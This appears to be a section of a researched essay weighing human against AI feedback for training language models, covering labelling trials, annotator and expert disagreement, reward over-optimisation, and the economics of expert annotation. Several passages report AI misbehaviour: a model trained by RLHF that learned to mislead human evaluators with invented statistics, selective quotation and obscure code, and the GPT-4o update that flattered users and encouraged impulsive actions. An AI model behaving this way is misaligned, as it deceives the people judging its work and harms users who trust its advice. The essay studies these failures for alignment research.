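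This result shows the clearest advantage for human feedback in gain per item, but the conditions differed in more than the feedback. The repair model was a copy of CodeGen, and the annotators who trained it had made as few edits as possible, so its repairs stayed close to what CodeGen would write. This matters because training on the dataset's own solutions, which were correct, left CodeGen slightly worse than no training. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the source of the repairs.

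The count of 122 also leaves out the 50 tasks where no repair passed. People wrote feedback on 172 tasks in all. Each task cost $23, which covered the feedback and a corrected program, for a total of about $4,000.

Every program in this comparison was wrong regardless of who was using it, and the task description usually contained enough information to identify the error. InstructGPT's feedback was worse than human feedback because the model lacked ability, not information. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues expected the gap between human and model feedback to narrow as models improved, and it very probably has.

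### Newer comparisons

A direct replication of Google's trial with current models is hard to find. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still cites the Google result for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback, and treats the effect of biased AI labels on training as a key question. Most newer comparisons use small models trained to classify or retrieve text, and performance on those tasks is easier to measure than the quality of an assistant.

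*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained four classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. With 3,800 training labels from each source, the classifiers performed as well on a GPT model's labels as on human ones, or slightly better, and slightly worse on a Qwen model's. Three of the four performed better with 24,774 GPT labels than with the 3,800 human ones. The larger GPT set cost a tenth as much as the human labels, making each GPT label about 65 times cheaper.

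*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) comes closest to testing performance on unfamiliar cases. It compares a system for retrieving accounting rules trained on 1,616 human-labelled examples with one trained on 4,930 examples that three language models had labelled unanimously. Human labels gave better results on rules that appeared in training, while model labels gave better results on rules that did not. The margins of error overlapped and only 25 rules were new, so this is slight evidence that the advantage of human labels shrinks on cases outside the training data.

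*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared human-labelled examples with examples written entirely by a language model for training text classifiers in many languages. With up to 100 examples, the two kinds were about equally useful. With 400, human data did better by up to 10% in languages with little or a moderate amount of text for training language models, and by up to 5% in the others. Human data also led to fewer failed training runs. The researchers did not try to vary the model's examples, which may explain some of the gap.

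*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) combines human and model feedback. A model writes a list of criteria for each medical or scientific question, and grades on those criteria serve as the reward. These rubrics agreed with human preferences more often when the model writing them had a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's guidance. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what each question required. An expert's knowledge of the question can therefore still help when a model does the writing and grading.

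### Agents that design the correction

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison about who designs a correction, whereas the earlier trials concern who labels the examples. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to correct ten faults in small open models, such as deception, flattery of the user's opinions and invented claims.

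Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator. It could then read the other agents' results and try again. The agents could not use answers from Claude or any stronger model as training data.

The score comes from three to five safety benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculate the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

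closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The score is the geometric mean of the shares. Shares of 80%, 50% and 20% give a score of 43%, but if any share is zero or below, the score is zero.

Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each and proposed 30 methods, covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human proposal, which the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake. The quoted rates are about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher. Five agents therefore cost about $128 for 6.4 hours, plus graphics processors, while one researcher cost up to $1,200.

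The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test or revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so chance inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high. The scoring rule also puts people with only one try at a disadvantage. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the general capability check and scored above zero, and a person who had seen that result might have fixed the problem.

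In its summary, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap, compared with 20% for people. But the 85% is the average of the agents' final results, while the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%.

There is better evidence that the agents' methods work. On all ten faults, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another test, agents that began from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. However, both groups had read the same literature, which reduces what a human idea could add.

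The methods lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These drops were within the margin of error, and the capability check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A real decline would matter for corrections that depend on context, because a model that follows instructions less closely will make less use of the facts a user gives it.

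About 74% of the methods built training data from the small model's own outputs, so the model generated much of its own training signal. People still chose the ten faults and the benchmarks. Nearly every user would consider most of those faults wrong, so the study didn't test whether an agent could design a correction specific to one clinic.

### When the judge is a model

Google's trial used people to judge outputs and the code trial used unit tests, so neither evaluation was likely to favour AI feedback. Sharma and colleagues used the same model and prompt to label the training pairs and to evaluate the finished models. This should favour models trained on AI feedback, because they are trained to match the preferences used to score them. Imitation still did at least as well, which makes their finding more convincing.

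In other trials, the judge's preferences could determine the result. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and model judges favoured more structured answers 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1% of the time. A model trained on such a judge's feedback may write more lists, and a similar judge will then score it higher whether or not readers like lists.

A model trained on a language model's labels can score higher when the same language model also labels the test set. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a model learned to find car features in adverts from a language model's labels alone. It scored 68.4% on adverts labelled by that language model and 55.2% on adverts labelled by people. The two sets contained different adverts, so the choice of labeller explains at most part of the gap.

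*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) studies how to learn from fewer human choices, but a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro makes the choices instead of people in both training and testing. The reward model learned from real human feedback, so its choices should resemble people's on common preferences. But if it missed a preference, a method could ignore that preference without scoring lower in the study.

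Model judges can also appear to favor a trained model more than people do, largely because they call fewer ties. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four model judges preferred the trained model 63.3% of the time and the original 13.3%. The majority of human judges preferred the trained model 50.7% of the time and the original 8.7%, with many more ties. Excluding ties, both groups favored the trained model at similar rates, 83% for model judges and 85% for people. The test was small, and its human judges were not experts.

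*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that scores for two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and model judges. The choice between scores and rankings also strongly affected how the trained models performed in evaluation. A trial that compares people's rankings with a model's scores therefore couldn't show whether a difference in results came from the source of the feedback or its form.

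### Results by type of task

| Task | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries and helpful conversation (Lee and colleagues) | People | About equal |
| Harmless conversation (Lee and colleagues) | People | Model labels ahead |
| Repairing simple programs in 2023 (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues) | Unit tests | Human feedback well ahead per item |
| Detecting hate speech (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*) | Labelled test items | About equal per item, model labels ahead per dollar |
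| Retrieving accounting rules (*IFRS Compliance Verification*) | Labelled test items | No clear difference |
| Classification in languages with less training text (*Better as Generators Than Classifiers*) | Labelled test items | Equal with up to 100 examples, human data ahead with 400 |
| Designing training methods (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) | Benchmarks, some with a model as grader | Agents ahead, under unequal conditions |

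Human feedback works better than model feedback where the model was weak at the task, as it was with programs in 2023 and with languages in which it had less training data. This advantage should shrink as models improve. Model labels work best when the same standard applies to everyone and the text contains what is needed to judge it.

The human annotators in these trials were given no facts about the case that the model lacked. Like the contractors who trained InstructGPT, they didn't know the people whose requests they judged, so a tie between them and a model doesn't show how well a model would do against the receptionist in Leeds. The studies of learning from users come closer, but they compare training with and without the user's words and mostly rely on model judges. A proper trial would train one model on labels from the people who made the requests and another on AI labels for the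 same answers, then have those people judge both models on new requests of their own.

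## The reliability of human judgement

Even if the people who made the requests judged the answers, the result would depend on how well they judged. The first half of premise 4 is that human judgement is reliable enough at the scale training needs. This assumption can fail in four ways. A contractor comparing two date programs may misread one and click the wrong button, which is random error. All the contractors may favour the program with more comments whether or not it works, which is a shared bias. Two contractors may read both programs carefully and still disagree about what makes a program good. Finally, the assistant may have learned to write programs that look right to contractors but aren't. Hiring more contractors corrects random error but does little about the other three problems.

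### Random error

OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Suppose every comparison has a better answer, and each contractor picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two contractors agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73,

which gives p = 0.84. A judge who was never wrong would supply one bit per comparison. One who is right 84% of the time supplies

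1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) = 0.36 bits.

Taking a majority vote among several annotators quickly reduces labelling errors. The majority is right 93% of the time with three annotators, 97% with five and 99% with nine. For training, though, it is usually better to spread the votes over more comparisons. Three votes on one comparison provide a total of 0.71 bits of information, while one vote on each of three comparisons provides 1.09. The reward model then averages out the errors across similar comparisons. With 16% of labels wrong at random, the expected update points in the same direction as it would with correct labels and is 68% as large. Extra votes on one item are more useful in a test set, where a wrong label causes a right answer to be marked wrong.

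*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging over many questions can separate models even when graders often disagree. The authors' company, Sovrano AI, had 47 business experts write 413 questions from their own cases and grade six models' answers, with two experts per answer. The two experts' rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.34, which means they put about 67% of pairs in the same order. That is no better than OpenAI's contractors, even though these graders were specialists who spent about five hours on each question. Yet about 100 questions were enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking at the 1% significance level.

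The calculation assumes that each person has a settled preference and sometimes misreports it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tested this on two datasets by comparing the scores each annotator gave to similar prompts. The typical annotator routinely gave inconsistent scores, defined as differing by at least 15 points. If an annotator has no settled preference, collecting more votes can't reveal one. But similar prompts can deserve different scores, as the receptionist's request does when it comes from Ohio instead of Leeds, so some of the apparent inconsistency may be good judgement.

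### Shared bias

The equation for p has a second solution, 0.16. People who are wrong 84% of the time agree with each other exactly as often as people who are right 84% of the time, so a developer can't tell from an agreement rate which group she has.

Suppose 20% of comparisons contain a trap, such as a confident tone in the worse answer, that fools 84% of annotators. The agreement rate is still 73%, but a single annotator is now right only 70% of the time. A majority vote of nine annotators raises this to 80%, and adding more doesn't help, because the panel already gets nearly all the ordinary comparisons right and nearly all the traps wrong. The reward model then learns to reward the misleading feature as if it were a quality people want.

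Models can share biases too. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) reports a case where agreement between models was a poor sign of accuracy. Two people independently judged what later astronomy papers had done with research questions, such as whether they had answered them. On 90 items, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.17, though this figure is uncertain because there were only two annotators. Frontier models reached 0.60 with each other but only 0.17 to 0.26 with the professional annotator. A developer who trusted a model judge because other models agreed with it would have greatly overestimated its agreement with the professional.

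A bias that annotators share needs a different remedy. If the bias is known, such as a preference for confident answers, the developer can measure it by showing annotators plain and confident versions of the same answer, and then correct for the difference. An unknown bias requires either an external check on a sample of items or judges who don't share it.

### Disagreement among experts

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that experts agree with each other more than contractors do, using mental health as the subject. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or compulsions, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists practised together on a rubric for 90 minutes. Each then scored every reply from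 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which model had written it.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than between the scorers. By convention, a value below 0.40 is poor. The overall value was 0.269, and values ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for "boundaries", or how clearly a reply states an AI system's limits.

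One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on boundaries. In an interview, this psychiatrist explained that a reply had to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional to get a high score. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second gave a 4.

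Interviews showed that the three psychiatrists held different clinical philosophies. The most lenient asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. The middle one asked whether the reply would encourage the user to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made the person close the chat. The strictest asked whether the reply suited the user's culture and stage of life. All three had understood the rubric, so more practice on it might only have pushed them to abandon standards they could defend.

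Some of the disagreement is less serious than the figures suggest. This form of the correlation counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently stricter than another, and having raters compare replies instead of scoring them would remove most of that effect. The correlation is also low when most replies are of similar quality, even if the scores are close, and here the scores typically deviated by about half a point. The abstract reports the greatest disagreement on suicide and self-harm, but the paper's table shows slightly more on hallucinations. The paper also contradicts itself about which end of its harm scales means more harm, so it is unclear whether the strictest psychiatrist thought the replies the most dangerous or the least. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, and with only three psychiatrists the study can show little more than that such disagreement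 occurs.

Another part of the disagreement came from missing facts about the patients. One psychiatrist said that the same reply might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, so each rater had to imagine who was receiving it. Two psychiatrists who picture different patients can give different scores and both be right. More information about the patient would settle this kind of disagreement, but the patients were invented, so the raters couldn't ask them for it.

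### What an average of standards teaches

If an average of k raters is the target, its reliability is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC),

where ICC is the correlation for one rater. With three psychiatrists this gives 0.525, the figure that Jafari and colleagues report, and nine would take it above 0.75, which counts as excellent. A panel of nine would therefore give nearly the same scores as another panel of nine. Those scores would still be an average of different standards, and possibly not one that any member of the panel holds.

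How a developer combines scores can determine what the model learns. Suppose reply P to a distressed user opens with a reminder that it comes from an AI, and reply Q doesn't. Two psychiatrists score Q one point higher, and the third scores P three points higher. P's average score is a third of a point higher, but Q wins a vote by two to one. Jafari and colleagues therefore call aggregation a policy choice.

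Averaging raters' scores can also favor a compromise. Suppose one psychiatrist prefers a reply at level 2 on a ten-point scale of directness, another prefers level 8, and each deducts the square of a reply's distance from their preferred level. The average score is highest at 5, which both consider wrong. A compromise on length does little harm, but for a person in crisis, a half-directive reply may work less well than either reply the psychiatrists wanted. Sometimes, though, a model can satisfy two different standards at once, as when a warm reply includes a short reminder that it comes from an AI.

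Developers can avoid averaging experts' scores by recording each expert's scores separately. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their philosophy before they start, so that the developer of a crisis line can give more weight to those whose approach suits it. They also suggest having a person review the replies the experts disagree on most. The developer of a general assistant can't choose a philosophy this way, because they don't know who will write to it next. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that even methods designed for diverse preferences may select one target from several acceptable ones.

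In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), Lin, Hirota and colleagues tried to teach a model the standards of individual experts. Nine experts had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. Before fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched their exact scores between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. After fine-tuning on a small number of each expert's scores, it matched them between 22% and 46% of the time.

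The researchers also tried editing a few of the model's parameters to store information about an expert. Adding the expert's written criteria to a description of their background lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. The experts wrote these criteria after scoring, so they may have rationalised decisions they had made by feel. The model was small and the editing method was designed for storing facts, so a stronger model might make better use of the same criteria in a prompt. The result is still a reason for caution about premise 2, because an expert can have a standard and be unable to put all of it into words.

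Using a model as the judge may hide disagreement between people without resolving it. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven readers choose between short stories by reasoning models and by ordinary ones. Overall, the readers chose the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, but one reader chose it 37% of the time and another 80%. A set of model judges, chosen for their agreement with average human ratings of earlier stories, preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs. A reward based on those judges would look far more reliable than one based on the readers, but it would train a model towards a preference that most of the readers didn't have.

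### Learning to mislead the judge

In all these studies, the system's outputs stay the same while people judge them. But during training, a model changes in response to the judgements, so it can learn to exploit the judges' mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a programming model of the same size solved algorithm problems. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they earned more for correct decisions. They could run the programs on tests of their own. The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning, on 250 questions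 per task:

| Reward used in training | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: reward model fitted to judgements of such arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: reward model fitted to general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

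Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. In the first row, the evaluators became less accurate than random guessing. If they had the same chance of error on every question, a majority vote of nine evaluators would be right only about 30% of the time, and adding more evaluators would make the result worse.

On the questions, the trained model invented statistics, picked out fragments of the passage that helped its case and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The original model had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its errors. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own three to five tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed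 27% of the full set of tests, but not the original model's, which passed 58%. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback, because training used two easy tests in place of human judgement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues chose them because students in a pilot study tended to write a few simple tests. The reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators. But the question-answering rewards came from human judgements. When the researchers trained on the true answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flaw lay in the reward, not in reinforcement learning itself. Those true answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Three minutes is very little for a passage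 of that length, so the experiment is mainly evidence about hurried judgement.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

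The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, copied to a forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. According to the article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI released it anyway because users in trials had liked it.

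These users were judging answers to their own requests, so they had context that InstructGPT's contractors lacked. That context didn't make their clicks a good measure of what would help them. A person who describes a plan to leave a job knows far more about that job than any contractor does, but may still click thumbs-up on praise for a bad plan. OpenAI changed other things in the same update and hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks, so how much they contributed to the problem is unknown.

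### Over-optimisation, measured

Training with a reward model can go wrong even if the judgements behind it are sound. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without new human labels. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and tracked the gold reward.

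They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward R, measured from the starting model's average, followed

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d).

The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the small reward model's errors cancel that gain. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, picking the best of about 12 answers gives the highest gold reward, and picking the best of about 1,400 is no better than drawing an answer at random. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The small reward model's score keeps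 rising throughout.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and adding comparisons helped once there were more than about 2,000. The KL penalty had no effect beyond that of stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on their settings.

Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the small reward model's score were the gold reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, the gold reward would rise by V / (V + N) of any gain in the score, where V is the variance of the gold reward and N is the variance of the noise. If N were a quarter of V, the gold reward would rise by 80% of the gain in the score, however far training went. The researchers attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the model will keep rewarding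 extra length after it stops helping.

The remedy for that is to collect new human judgements of the model's current answers. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance d into k rounds and training a new reward model for each round adds β × d × log k to the gold reward. Pong agents that learned only from feedback collected at the start also needed later feedback.

A model made all the labels, so over-optimisation would affect AI feedback as well. The collapse under majority-vote rewards was an extreme form of over-optimisation. The curves also leave out any difference between what people choose and what they want, and that difference was the problem with the thumbs-up clicks.

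*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as DPO, which skip the reward model, still follow the same kind of curve, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. It is less clear how much collecting more human judgements would help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect.

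### The ceiling argument

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made a more general objection in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. A person who rates an answer before anyone acts on it is predicting whether it would work. A system trained on these predictions can't discover a better strategy that the rater fails to recognise as better, so the rater's understanding limits what the system can achieve. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from consequences in the world, such as a learner's exam results. AlphaZero learned from wins and losses. If masters had graded its moves instead, training would have discouraged good moves that they disliked.

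Human comparisons gradually become less useful for training as a model's answers improve. When a judge's accuracy at picking the better answer falls from 84% to 60%, each comparison is about a twelfth as useful. At 50%, it is useless. Below 50%, as with the evaluators who did worse than chance, training on the judge's choices makes the model worse.

The ceiling can be well above what people can do themselves, because judging is often easier than doing, as the simulated robot's backflips showed. Giving judges more time also raises the ceiling, as the untimed readers showed on the 5,000-token passages. The argument is weak when the goal is a personal wish. If the woman with the wedding speech reads a draft with all its consequences in mind and still doesn't want the joke, she isn't missing a better strategy.

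Silver and Sutton also object to prejudgement, not to human feedback itself. They accept feedback from somebody who has eaten the cake, and expect it to be more useful than an expert's opinion of the recipe. The gardener in Dundee can report in August how his tomatoes did. But outcomes can take a long time to appear, and other factors affect them. One of the psychiatrists said that a reply telling someone "you're doing fine" might feel supportive now and delay treatment for years. The developer would have replaced the model long before learning of that result.

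### Help with judging

Another reply to the ceiling argument is to give the judge help from a model. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. On programs with errors that a model had made naturally, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. It also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. When the researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", it helped them find hundreds of errors the raters had missed, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

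CriticGPT also reported bugs that weren't there, which could lead a person to reject a good program. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mostly by throwing out false alarms. That would be hard to keep up if the critic learned to make false alarms convincing. CriticGPT was trained on human judgements, so the over-optimisation curves apply to it as well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that most research on helping evaluators, whether by critiques, debate or breaking a task into parts, hadn't tested the help on errors that mislead people.

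Simpler aids can reduce ordinary disagreement. In *EuroExec*, the expert who wrote each question also wrote a checklist of what a good answer must contain. Experts agreed more when their rankings were derived from the checklists (a correlation of 0.43) than when they ranked the answers directly (0.34). The question writers knew the cases from their own work, so the checklists also gave other experts facts they might not have had.

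## The cost of human correction and how to use less of it

The second half of premise 4 is that human judgement is affordable at the scale training needs. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues put the price of 5,000 comparisons of short clips at $36, or about 0.7 cents each. A lawyer who earns $400 an hour and needs 15 minutes to compare two legal answers costs $100 per comparison, roughly 14,000 times as much. Few labels are that expensive, but the market has shifted considerably toward more expensive ones.

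### From microtasks to professionals

Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that opened in 2005, paid people a few cents a time for small jobs such as labelling a picture or transcribing a recording. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that Amazon stopped accepting new customers in July 2026 and then announced that the marketplace would close on 30 September. Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment" of its services, so the closure doesn't prove that models had replaced the workers. Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser, said the marketplace had been declining for years because Amazon neglected it and workers left for its competitors.

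Those competitors include Scale AI, Prolific and Mercor, which recruit people to train AI models. Much of the new work requires a profession. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on pay, describes experts who write clinical cases, legal questions or mathematical problems that are hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from October, adds that experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific. The two articles give these hourly rates:

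| Work | Rate per hour | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | Recruiters' adverts, in PYMNTS |
| Condensed-matter physicists | $170 | Recruiters' adverts, in PYMNTS |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | Recruiters' adverts, in PYMNTS |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | Mercor's adverts, in Dagens PS |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | Mercor's adverts, in Dagens PS |
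| Mercor's experts on average | $111 | Mercor's website, in Dagens PS |
| AI trainers in general | $31 | Mercor's summary of pay websites, in Dagens PS |

Most of these rates are offers, and Dagens PS warns that adverts for this work promise more than many people get. The $400 rate is close to the top of the market. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiled itself, compared the typical hourly rates that platforms advertised to US residents on 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance, they ranged from $24 at one company to $300 at another.

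The best figures on total spending are for Mercor, which started in 2023 as a hiring service. According to financial documents seen by The Information, the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025 (*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). About 91% came from developers of foundation models, the large general models behind chat assistants. Gross revenue includes contractors' pay, which is 60–70% of what Mercor bills, according to a Bloomberg figure in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

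Other figures are Mercor's own claims. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports that in November its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced sales of $250 million in the latest month. That is a rate of $3 billion a year. He has also said that AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. Mercor has good reason to say this while it is recruiting experts and raising money, but if the claim is even roughly true, expert correction is limited by a shortage of people as well as by its price.

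### Finding something to correct

An hourly rate understates the cost of a correction when the expert first has to find a mistake. If an expert takes h hours to write a problem, earns w dollars an hour, and the model fails a share f of the problems, then

cost per correction = w × h / f.

At Mercor's average of $111 and one hour per problem, a correction costs $222 when the model fails half the problems and $2,220 when it fails one in twenty. Each correction therefore costs more as the model improves, even if pay stays the same.

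Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, trains models for Surge AI. Dagens PS reports that he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest ChatGPT, and gets an answer half an hour later. This is only one mathematician's experience, and models have improved unusually fast in mathematics. The formula also applies only to corrections that someone has to search for. The receptionist in Leeds, for example, comes across the date error while doing her job, and reporting it costs the developer nothing.

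### How working conditions affect the signal

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems data workers in the United States face. These are problems for the developer too. The evaluators whom a trained model misled so often had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage.

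A time limit makes each judgement cheaper but can also make it less accurate, so it may not save money overall. Suppose a lawyer who takes 15 minutes picks the better answer 84% of the time. Her judgement costs $100 and carries about 0.37 bits of information. With a five-minute limit, the cost falls to $33. If her accuracy falls to 70%, each judgement carries 0.12 bits, so three hurried judgements provide about as much information as one careful one for the same $100. If it falls to 65%, the three carry only 0.20 bits in total. This calculation assumes her mistakes are random, so it overstates the value of hurried judgements if hurried people are all misled by the same confident tone.

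Projects can also end suddenly. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely after a security breach in March 2026, Outlook Business reports. One worker in the Dagens PS article lost access to an account after being accused of cheating, which the worker denies, and was not paid for $3,000 of work. Annotators need practice with a developer's instructions before they apply them consistently, and that practice is wasted when they leave. A worker who fears losing an account may also choose the answer that other annotators seem likely to give, which would remove the unusual judgements that a context-dependent correction needs. None of these reports measures either effect.

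Some annotators use a model to do their work. The Next Web cites a 2023 study from Switzerland in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to complete their tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a more recent finding that 34% of Prolific participants say they use language models for open-ended questions. Neither figure comes from people comparing a model's answers for training. The rate could be lower for comparisons, which only require clicking on an answer, and higher for written critiques, which take much more effort.

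A developer in this position pays for human feedback and receives AI feedback. The usual checks may not reveal it. Suppose that people and a popular chat model are each right 84% of the time, and that a third of the labels secretly come from that model. Two labels from the model always agree, and other pairs agree 73% of the time, so overall agreement rises:

1/9 × 100% + 8/9 × 73% = 76%.

The labels are no more accurate than before, but they look slightly more reliable. Test questions with known answers, which catch careless workers, don't catch this either, because a model answers most of them correctly.

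### What the spending shows

Google estimated in 2023 that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Developers still spend hundreds of millions of dollars on people, which is good evidence that they value what people supply, but much weaker evidence that a human label is better than a model's label on the same comparison.

Spending on human correction can grow quickly while people make a shrinking share of the corrections, partly because more spending needn't mean more judgements. If two-thirds of Mercor's $614 million went to contractors at $111 an hour, it paid for about 3.7 million hours, or 15 million judgements of 15 minutes each. At five cents a task, the same money would have bought about eight billion microtasks.

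Developers also pay for rubrics and tests, not only labels. An expert who writes a hard legal problem with a known answer provides an external check that a company can use on every model it builds, without her further help. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that Mercor will use its new funds to help train and test AI agents on professional tasks. Nobody has published how developers divide their spending between labels, rubrics and tests.

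*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, gives some clues about where spending on human correction is heading. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds simulated software in which a model can practise tasks and learn from the results. Mercor also forecast that its gross margin would rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030, which would mean that direct costs such as contractors' pay fall from about two-thirds of its revenue to less than half. Mercor still considers human experts irreplaceable in high-stakes fields such as law, but it has a commercial interest in that view because it supplies them.

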